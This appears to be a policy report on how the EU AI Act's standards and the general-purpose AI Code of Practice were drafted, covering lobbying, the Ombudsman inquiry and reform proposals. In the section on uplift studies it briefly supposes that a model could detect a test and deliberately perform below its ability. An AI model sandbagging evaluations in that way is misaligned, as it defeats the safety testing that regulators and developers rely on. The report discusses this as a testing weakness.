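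The high-risk rules do cover some large-scale harm. AI that helps run an electricity grid is on the Act's list, so its provider has to consider blackouts. The gap is the harm a model could cause when someone else uses it, or when nobody is directing it.

The model's developer may not have to run these tests either. The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a short piece of text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but training it on twice as much text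 would put it above. A hiring company that builds on the model trained on less text may be using one that nobody had to test for catastrophic risks.

### What the Code of Practice requires

In CSET's summary, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission doesn't appear to have requested a harmonised standard for any of these duties. For now, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025 takes the place of a standard. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last one deals with catastrophic risk.

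Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer takes these steps before releasing a model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.
2. It describes how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
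3. It compares the results with limits it has already set, leaving a safety margin.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or holds the model back.
5. It explains its reasons in a report for the AI Office, which supervises these models.

The developer chooses the limits on acceptable risk. For cyberattacks, it might define one tier as the ability to break into a small, undefended network and the next as the ability to break into a well-defended company, and decide that a model in the higher tier needs certain safeguards before release. The code requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. JTC 21's draft on risk management and NIST's framework also leave the acceptable level of risk to the company, but a developer that signs the code has to justify its choice to a regulator.

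The code's firm numbers concern procedure, and it sets no figure for how much help with a weapon is too much. For example, it describes at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for most tests. A developer's disclosure rules normally can't delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 working days.

Independent evaluators must also test the model. The drafters kept this requirement after discussions about removing it, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. A developer can go without outside testing in two cases. The first is when it searches early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and fails to appoint anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is no more dangerous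 than an earlier "safe reference model". That earlier model may date from before the code, so it may never have gone through these steps. This second exception matters less for the most advanced models, which usually outscore the models of mid-2025.

The code is clearly stricter than the Commission's request to JTC 21 in how it defines "state of the art". The request uses the term to mean accepted good practice, but the code's glossary defines it as something that "goes beyond best practice", so a developer can't reject a test just because it is new.

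### The legal weight of the code

A developer that follows the code gets less protection than one that follows a cited harmonised standard. Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Following the standard would give them a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers, which following the code does not. According to the preamble of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), following the code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

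| | Code of practice | Cited harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | For this code, experts chosen by the AI Office | Standards bodies, by consensus |
| Who checks it | The AI Office and the AI Board of member states | The Commission |
| What following it gives | A way to demonstrate compliance | A presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |
| Other ways to comply | Allowed, but the developer must show they are adequate | Allowed, but the developer must make the whole argument itself |

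The difference would matter if a developer followed the code exactly in testing whether a model could help with biological weapons, and the AI Office thought the test missed something important. The developer would then have to defend the test. If a cited standard had prescribed the test, the AI Office would instead have to prove it inadequate.

Signing the code still has advantages. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. Twenty-six companies signed soon after publication, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

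Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers developers' duties, and both found this one adequate in August 2025. If the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU. The Act doesn't specify what general validity would add, but it may mean that developers could no longer choose another way to comply.

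The duties began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them for new models a year later, but has to wait until August 2027 for older ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

The EU AI Act is unclear about what would happen if a standard covered only one of the four duties, such as security. Read literally, Article 55 could end developers' right to rely on the code for all four as soon as that standard was published. A recital supports a more sensible reading, because it links the presumption of conformity to the AI Office's finding that a standard is "suitable to cover the relevant obligations". On that reading, the code would probably remain available for the other three.

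### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The code's drafters didn't need consensus, unlike JTC 21's experts. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and because they had no financial interest in the outcome. Most worked in computer science or AI governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

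Euronews (2025) reported that some 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. A first consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336. The chairs decided what to do with the responses. The process took about nine months from the chairs' appointment, far less time than the European standard on quality management took.

Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access* describes this as a structural advantage. The investigation, based on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, was conducted jointly by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, both of which campaign against corporate lobbying.

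According to the investigation, nearly 400 organisations took part, and about 350 of them had no access to the developers' workshops. They attended large online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. They had to submit questions in advance. Other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Civil society groups got a single workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant from the rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

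Google complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the numbers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the workshops, which implies a list of just over 30, so developers were probably fewer than one in ten of the organisations. But a developer that could discuss a draft with the people writing it had a much better chance of changing the text than a charity hoping others would vote for its question.

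The two groups asked the Commission for comment and had received no reply when they published. In their introductions to the drafts, the chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". The developers' special position has some basis in law. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite them "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". The developers are also the only companies the duties bind, and they know their models best. However, the same article tells the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people. The groups' sources also reported that the minutes of the developers' separate workshops were not shared, which is harder to defend than holding the workshops separately.

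The groups also complained about the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported in June that they were taking this complaint to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The groups give no example of a summary leaving out an inconvenient point, though this could easily happen. A professor of public management told them that ties like Wavestone's to Microsoft are not automatically a conflict of interest.

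Developers also had some leverage that no one has in a standards committee, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Campaign groups such as Reporters Without Borders, which walked out, lacked this leverage because the code didn't depend on their signatures.

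### How the list of compulsory risks changed

Outsiders can compare what participants asked for with what changed because the Commission published the drafts. They can't do this for most of JTC 21's work. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had five compulsory risks, and the third draft and the final code had four.

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
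|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | For "potential consideration" | Developer considers it and decides whether it is systemic |
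| Privacy violations, child sexual abuse images, harm to the environment | Developer considers them | For "potential consideration" | Developer considers them and decides whether they are systemic |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they used identical wording in papers they gave to EU member states. The next draft included the change. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything available from JTC 21, because both the request and the result are on record. It doesn't prove that the papers caused the change, since other participants may have asked for the same thing and the chairs gave their own reasons for it.

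The chairs said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced models, and that other laws or other parts of the Act dealt better with the rest. This reasoning has some merit, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", and even a fairly weak model can rank CVs unfairly. But the definition also mentions a model's reach, and the second draft had warned that one model's bias could spread to many products built on it.

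The chairs' other argument, that different rules cover discrimination, depends on those rules working. For hiring software, those are the Act's high-risk rules, which have been postponed. Until they apply, the Act's main protections against discrimination by a hiring tool are missing, and the developer of the tool's underlying model can decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

The final code is somewhat stricter on this than the third draft. When developers look for further systemic risks, they have to draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and concentration of power, though they could still conclude that none of these qualifies.

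The third draft weakened other passages. It removed all of the second draft's measurable targets, such as setting an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks identified. The second draft had also required developers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which the chairs said was closer to the Act.

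The definition of "state of the art", by contrast, became stricter. In the third draft, a test could qualify through "relevant industry consensus", which would have let developers decide together what was good enough. The final glossary dropped this option. Outside evaluation also remained, although a non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had pushed back against it.

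Developers' access therefore seems to have affected the treatment of discrimination more than that of catastrophic risk. The choice of drafters plausibly explains this. Several of them had worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and they could keep a requirement that most developers disliked, as long as enough companies still signed. Thirteen specialists in discrimination law might well have produced a different list. In JTC 21, a determined group of companies could have delayed the same clauses by opposing consensus.

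### Severe risks at NIST, ETSI and the Frontier Model Forum

Developers that follow the code still need detailed test methods, which the code mostly lacks. NIST is working on some of these, in its consortium's group on chemical and biological security and in its draft guidance on uplift, meaning how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The code lists uplift studies as an example of a suitable test, so a European regulator could end up judging a study that follows American guidance.

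The UK government intended its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) to feed into a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) with basic security requirements. The government's earlier consultation, *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, explained that the work mainly concerned attacks on AI, not wider safety or attacks carried out with AI. A company could sell a model that is protected against tampering but writes malicious software for anyone who asks. Good security does reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

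Like MLCommons, the non-profit Partnership on AI has a formal link with ISO and IEC's AI committees. But Roberts and Ziosi found that the committees appeared to have weak relationships with government AI safety institutes, which develop many of the tests for advanced models. In Europe, the institutes can also influence developers through the code. Its signatories have to consider relevant information from the institutes' international network when they identify risks, if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

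The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, can act faster than a formal committee and has direct access to people who build the models. But its member companies help write tests that they will later have to pass, and workers and consumers have no guaranteed place there. Industry's own ecolabels were the weakest in the study by Darnall and colleagues, but there seems to be no similar comparison for AI safety tests.

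The Forum's technical reports have no legal force, but they could gain some. A developer could cite one as evidence that its tests are state of the art, though the final glossary makes it harder to rely on common practice alone. ISO and IEC also have a procedure for approving specifications that outside organisations have written. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts bring less scrutiny and a greater risk that companies will capture the process.

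Safety organisations can supply text too. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template built around the code's four compulsory risks that a developer could adapt as its own policy. A small developer without a policy team might well use much of it, which would give METR some influence without a seat on any committee.

### Whether to standardise now

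Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is fairly settled, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations. A formal committee has to reach consensus, and the methods it is considering may have changed by the time it finishes. ISO, for example, might standardise how a company organises its risk management, and that standard could refer to tests written by safety institutes and industry consortia.

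Ziosi was a vice-chair of the code's working group on risk assessment, so she had helped write a fast alternative to a formal standard. That experience is relevant, but it may have made her more favourable to the approach. She and Roberts don't present their case study on bias as representative of every risk.

One of the obstacles they found is smaller for weapons. Countries disagree about what counts as fair, and one interviewee said that a fairness rule used in the United States would be illegal in the United Kingdom, but hardly any government wants a chatbot to help the public make nerve agents. Secrecy is a bigger problem for weapons, because a published test for weapons assistance could reveal dangerous information, and developers could train a model to pass it.

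The case for starting early is that developers will otherwise set their own standards. If ISO or JTC 21 waits until frontier testing methods have settled, the first draft will probably come from the companies that have been doing the testing. An existing text is hard to set aside, as JTC 21's reuse of ISO/IEC 42001 showed.

Roberts and Ziosi's own account of the internet supports this argument. Newer organisations displaced ISO in setting internet standards and did well, but their standards made networks work together, which every company wanted. Companies have less reason to write strong safety standards without outside pressure, and faster organisations don't change that. The code's chairs worked quickly and independently, but only because the AI Office appointed them and developers faced the threat of common rules under the Act if the code failed.

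The main argument against starting early is that an immature test could become law. In a hypothetical uplift study, for example, 100 people without scientific training attempt a laboratory task, half of them with a model's help. Fifteen of the 50 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 50 without it, so the measured uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. If a standard set the limit at 25 points, the model would pass, even though its real uplift might be well above that. Measuring uplift to within five points would take about 460 people in each group.

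Even a larger trial could mislead, because the task might be a poor substitute for making a weapon, or the model might detect the test and deliberately perform below its ability. Developers following the code must guard against that kind of deception, but they may fail. If the Commission cited a standard with a flawed test, a developer that passed would benefit from the presumption of conformity until somebody corrected the standard. The chairs gave a similar reason for keeping the code flexible, warning in the third draft against locking in too few risks or techniques "at this time of high uncertainty".

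A weak standard could also displace the code, since developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard appears. A company that dislikes outside evaluation might therefore support an early standard that doesn't require it. The AI Office could reject that standard as unsuitable, but it would be under pressure to approve a text the industry had agreed on.

A standards body could avoid much of this danger by standardising test conditions and leaving the choice of tests to a list that the AI Office updates. It could require independent evaluators, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough participants for a reliable result, and publication of the main findings. It could set these requirements without knowing the best way to test a model for biological weapons risk in 2028. The code already contains much of this, and the chairs recommended reviewing the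 code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

Such a standard would still need to establish who decides how much uplift is acceptable. If it left that decision to developers, as the code does, and also gave them a presumption of conformity for following the procedure, the AI Office would find it harder to challenge a limit that was too high.

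## What the European Ombudsman found, and proposals to change the process

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted JTC 21's members, complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates maladministration, meaning failures by EU institutions to act properly. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, so the complaint was against the Commission. The group argued that the Commission had a duty to make the two bodies work openly because their standards become part of EU law.

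The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents to the public. It also asked for a better balance of interests.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September with a letter to the Commission's president. The letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions about the Commission's monitoring, the openness of the process and who takes part. In January the Commission had told the campaign group that it was "not responsible for the content" of the standards bodies' work, or for how they produce it. Anjinho found this "difficult to reconcile with recent case law", because the Court of Justice expects the Commission to monitor that work in detail. She added that standards meant to protect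 fundamental rights involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

She also asked to inspect six sets of documents, including the results of the Commission's reviews of drafts, the records of JTC 21's inclusiveness group, and a list of the committee's members with their employers, which the campaign group had tried and failed to get.

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission answered on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline Anjinho had set. It called the quotation incomplete because it had also told the group that it could refuse to endorse a finished standard. It now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting. It listed improvements it had made since the 2016 James Elliott judgment, such as a new template for its requests and guidance for officials who check standards.

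The Commission conceded less on openness. EU law lets people request documents that an institution holds, and the Commission replied that JTC 21's papers are on a platform belonging to CEN and ISO. But five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act, and a few of their colleagues, can open the committee's folders there. If the Commission doesn't count as holding documents its officials can read, an institution could avoid the access law by storing files on another organisation's server.

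The campaign group never fully tested this argument. After the responsible department turned down its request in August 2025, the group did not ask the Commission to reconsider, the usual step before going to court.

### The inspection and the decision

By the end of April, Anjinho had received the documents for inspection, including some the Commission had obtained from the standards bodies. She wrote in a letter of 30 April that the documents had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

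Anjinho still had doubts about transparency. The Court of Justice had ruled that the public must have access to finished standards, but it hadn't decided whether the same applies to minutes or lists of participants. The Commission had argued, correctly, that the ruling gives nobody a right to such papers, but the ruling also doesn't exclude such a right. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness during drafting, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

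The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of their standards was meaningful, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and issued "a series of suggestions", which it doesn't have to follow. The summary doesn't list them, but they probably concern the two matters from her April letter.

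The Ombudsman examined whether the Commission had committed maladministration, not whether anyone dominates JTC 21, though industry groups may cite the decision as proof that nobody does. A committee could consist almost entirely of company employees without any maladministration by the Commission, as long as the Commission had encouraged others to join and checked the results. The summary gives no breakdown of the members, and it isn't clear whether Anjinho ever received the list of employers.

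The Ombudsman's opinion of the Commission's checks is better evidence, because she had asked for the results of interim reviews that the Commission hasn't published. But by then the Commission had cited only one of the main AI Act standards, EN 18286 on quality management. The standards on bias and human oversight will be a harder test of those checks, because the Commission will have to judge whether their clauses protect people's rights well enough.

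### The measures to speed up JTC 21

While the inquiry was open, CEN and CENELEC changed how JTC 21 works. Their technical boards, which supervise the committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an "exceptional package of measures" for the delayed standards.

| Stage | Usual procedure | Delayed AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group writes the text | A small group of already active experts finishes it, and the working group gets it for final comments |
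| Public enquiry | The working group revises the draft in response to comments | If the result is positive, the comments wait for the next version |
| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the revised text | National bodies skip the vote if the enquiry result is positive |

The small group took over work on six drafts, which CEN-CENELEC didn't name. They are probably the six that had not reached public enquiry by early 2026, including the one on risk management.

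The delay in dealing with comments may matter more than the missing vote. A patients' charity might point out during the enquiry that a test for bias ignores disability. The national bodies could agree and still approve the draft for publication without a correction, because companies need a standard soon. If the Commission cited that version in full, providers could benefit from the presumption of conformity until a new version replaced it. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the new version straight after publication, but CEN-CENELEC gave no date for finishing it.

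CEN-CENELEC said it had consulted the funded stakeholder organisations before deciding, but did not say whether they had agreed. Its announcement names no objectors. CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as open because the working groups still see each draft and anyone can comment during the enquiry.

This defence has some merit, because a small group can avoid many of the long arguments over single words that had worn out people with little time. Someone with five hours a week may be better off reading one finished draft than following months of meetings.

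Overall, though, the measures narrowed participation. Drafting went to people who were already active, whose employers likely pay for their time. The other working group members now comment on the text instead of writing it, and outsiders' comments can't improve the first version of an approved draft. The drafting group may well include a representative of consumers or small firms, but the announcement doesn't list its members.

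JTC 21 finished the draft on risk management two months after the decision, so the measures may have sped up the drafting. But the catalogue dates for risk management and logging are March and May 2027, later than the target of the end of 2026.

The case for skipping the formal vote has been weaker since July 2026, when lawmakers postponed the Act's duties. EN 18286 had an ordinary formal vote and was adopted about six months after its enquiry ended. If the catalogue dates assume no formal vote, a similar delay would move the other two standards to between September and November 2027. That is still before the duties start in December, but companies would have almost no time to apply the standards. CEN and CENELEC therefore have to choose between correcting the first version and giving companies time to prepare.

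### What each proposal would change

Critics have proposed several other changes, and each one deals with only part of the influence that committee members describe.

| Proposal | What it would affect | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Publish employers and minutes | One company's staff speaking for several countries without outsiders noticing | Who can afford to attend |
| Make consultants name their clients | Companies that take part through somebody else | Companies that openly send their own staff |
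| Apply the rules for Commission expert groups | The share of places that companies hold | Who supplies the first draft |
| Give funded organisations a vote | The final decision | Drafting, and the national committees |
| Give them more money | Lack of time and experience | Companies' presence in many national committees |
| Have the Commission write the rules | Drafting and consensus inside JTC 21 | Lobbying of the Commission |

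### Publishing affiliations, minutes and clients

The Commission objects to publishing committee papers mainly because national standards bodies sell standards, and a late draft may be so close to the finished standard that fewer people would buy the final version. This concern is reasonable for drafts, although less revenue is at stake now that the public has a right to read cited standards for free. Since nobody sells minutes or a table of employers, the concern hardly applies to them.

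Members might also speak less frankly if their competitors could read what they had said. Minutes could leave out names and record only the arguments and the outcome, with a list of members' employers published separately. Readers could then see which companies had employees on the committee, but still not which company had argued for a particular clause.

The Commission could try to require some of this in its standardisation request. If it has to extend or replace the current request in February 2027, it could add a requirement that CEN and CENELEC publish how many experts come from each type of employer. They could refuse, but they would be turning down work their members have already spent years on.

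Consultancies that sign the EU's lobbying register already have to disclose the clients they lobby for, so a similar rule for JTC 21 could be workable even if consultants object that their contracts forbid them to name clients. The rule could cover only clients who pay for standards work, so consultants wouldn't have to publish their whole customer list. But it would be easy to get around. A client could pay for general advice on AI regulation and expect the consultant to look after its interests in the committee, or it could work through a trade association.

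### The rules for expert groups

The Commission has formal rules for the expert groups that advise it on new laws and policies. Corporate Europe Observatory wants standards committees to have similar rules on balance, conflicts of interest and transparency.

The European Commission objects that its experts must declare they have no conflict of interest. Companies that sell AI systems couldn't do that, so JTC 21 would lose "much needed technical industry expertise". The Commission also argues that industry's central role is reasonable because companies are the main users of the standards.

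The point about conflicts of interest is right if JTC 21 copies the rules for independent experts word for word. But the Commission's 2016 rules require conflict-of-interest declarations only from people who join a group in a personal capacity. Companies and trade associations can join openly as organisations if they have signed the lobbying register. JTC 21 could do the same, but it would have to give up the principle that its experts speak only for themselves, which few of the people Gornet interviewed seem to have taken literally.

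A rule on balance would be harder to copy, because the Commission chooses the members of its expert groups, whereas national standards bodies send people to JTC 21. If each body sent one person, a company employee, the committee would be unbalanced though no single body had caused it, so someone would need the power to turn people away. The Commission also says it would first have to assess how publishing a group's membership and papers would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. It should do that assessment, but the need for one is not an argument against publication.

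Critics have also suggested more outside supervision. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, argues for "independent and participatory oversight". This would keep industry's knowledge in the committee, but the overseers would need to understand the drafts well, and JTC 21 is already short of active people who do.

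### Votes and money for the stakeholder organisations

None of the four funded organisations has a vote in JTC 21. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have the right to submit a formal opinion under a CEN-CENELEC procedure, but an opinion can't defeat a draft.

Giving trade unions and consumers a vote would probably require changing the law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an amendment, summarised in the European Parliament's legislative database, on who may take decisions about standards it requests. The amended regulation reserves the main decisions for national standards bodies. One aim was to limit the power of companies in ETSI, the European telecommunications body, where they can vote directly. If lawmakers made an exception for trade unions and consumers, companies would probably ask for one too.

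The votes might not change much. One vote each for four organisations, beside 34 national members, would be about a tenth of the total before any weighting. That could decide a close ballot, but the committee settles most of the wording long before the ballot. ECOS (2025) asked instead for "alternative mechanisms to traditional voting" to make up for civil society's small numbers. One possibility would be to send a clause back to the working group, once only, if a funded organisation sustains an objection about fundamental rights. This would give the organisation influence earlier but cause more delay.

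More money would help with the shortage of time, which committee members complain about most. If a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's whole grant of €366,000 would pay for fewer than four people to cover machinery, protective equipment, AI and everything else. One extra AI expert for each of the four organisations would cost €400,000, less than a tenth of their current yearly total of €4.2 million. A half-time civil society expert on each of the 27 EU countries' AI committees would cost another €1.35 million. The national experts may be the better investment, because the national committees decide the votes and have the fewest civil society members.

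The European Commission points out that, according to its own evaluation, the grants have grown and mostly cover the organisations' costs. But those are the costs of the work the organisations do now, and don't include meetings they can't afford to attend. The same evaluation found other obstacles that money would only partly remove, including the length of the process, the way standards bodies are run, and a lack of skills. Organisations that depend on the Commission for money may also hesitate to criticise it, though ETUC and ECOS have openly criticised the regulation.

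JTC 21's inclusiveness group is a cheaper attempt to deal with the same problem. SBS and ETUC started it in January 2023, and it meets monthly. The Commission, SBS, some civil society organisations and a few industry representatives are active in it. Its newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026, makes it much easier for newcomers to find out what is happening, but the group can't change a draft or pay anyone to attend. After its 2025 questionnaire, the group proposed several measures to make the process more inclusive. CEN-CENELEC keeps these proposals on its internal platform, where the people who might benefit from them can't read them.

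### Taking decisions away from the committees

The Commission could avoid JTC 21 by writing common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it values standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. Aissani and Ruiz (2025), writing for ECOS in *European standards*, accept alternative routes only as a fallback and only if they are inclusive.

That condition matters because a company that loses its place in a drafting group will lobby the Commission instead. Under common specifications, companies would gain less from having an employee as editor or staff in seven delegations, and more from access to officials. Access also mattered for the code of practice, where developers had their own workshops with the drafters.

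*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes limits on what any standard may decide. Lawmakers would forbid the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and would write laws precise enough to leave the standards bodies little discretion. The two proposals only work well together. The AI Act is already in force and isn't that precise, so the ban alone would leave choices about values and rights to each AI provider.

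### The new standardisation regulation

Several of these ideas could become law through the revision of Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the relationship between the EU and its standards bodies. The European Commission (2025) opened the consultation in September 2025, promising a system that would be faster, more responsive to policy and more inclusive, "especially for SMEs and startups".

In their responses, ETUC wanted standards to serve workers' rights and social justice as well as industry, while the German industry federation BDI wanted to keep the current system's strengths and make targeted changes where it has clear weaknesses (*Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation*, 2025).

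The Commission published its proposal on 6 October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure "effective participation" by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. It would also set new transparency and accountability requirements for these bodies and let the public read standards developed under EU law in free online repositories.

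The duties on national bodies could be the most useful part, because those bodies control the votes, but their usefulness will depend on what they require. A national body could easily meet a duty to invite a patients' group, but a duty to waive the group's fees or pay its expert would make a real difference.

Much of the rest of the proposal is meant to speed up standard-setting. The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work, and allow more use of specifications written elsewhere. "Interim deliverables" could support conformity before the full standard is ready. Common specifications would remain a fallback.

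These changes could work against the duties on participation. Shorter projects favour people who can start immediately, and an interim text could have legal consequences before most outsiders have read it. Specifications from other organisations would also give more influence to companies that already write them, such as the AI developers that do not take part in JTC 21. However, the proposal includes conditions and safeguards for such texts, and lawmakers could require those organisations to meet the same standards of openness. A shorter process would also cost a small organisation less to follow in full.

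The proposal also includes a central body, the Expert Centre on European Standardisation, to provide "strategic steering", according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) also discusses a new Chief Standardisation Officer. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, welcomes the proposal and expects it to benefit open-source communities.

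Small firms are less satisfied, although the Commission had promised them particular attention. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press text from the association SMEunited, warns that their role could shrink to supporting EU legislation. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited and two other organisations welcomed the proposal's aims on 3 December but called for stronger representation.

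The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and negotiations on a law like this often take more than a year, so JTC 21 will probably finish the first versions of the AI Act standards under the present rules. The new regulation is more likely to affect the second versions, which are also supposed to address comments from the shortened enquiries.
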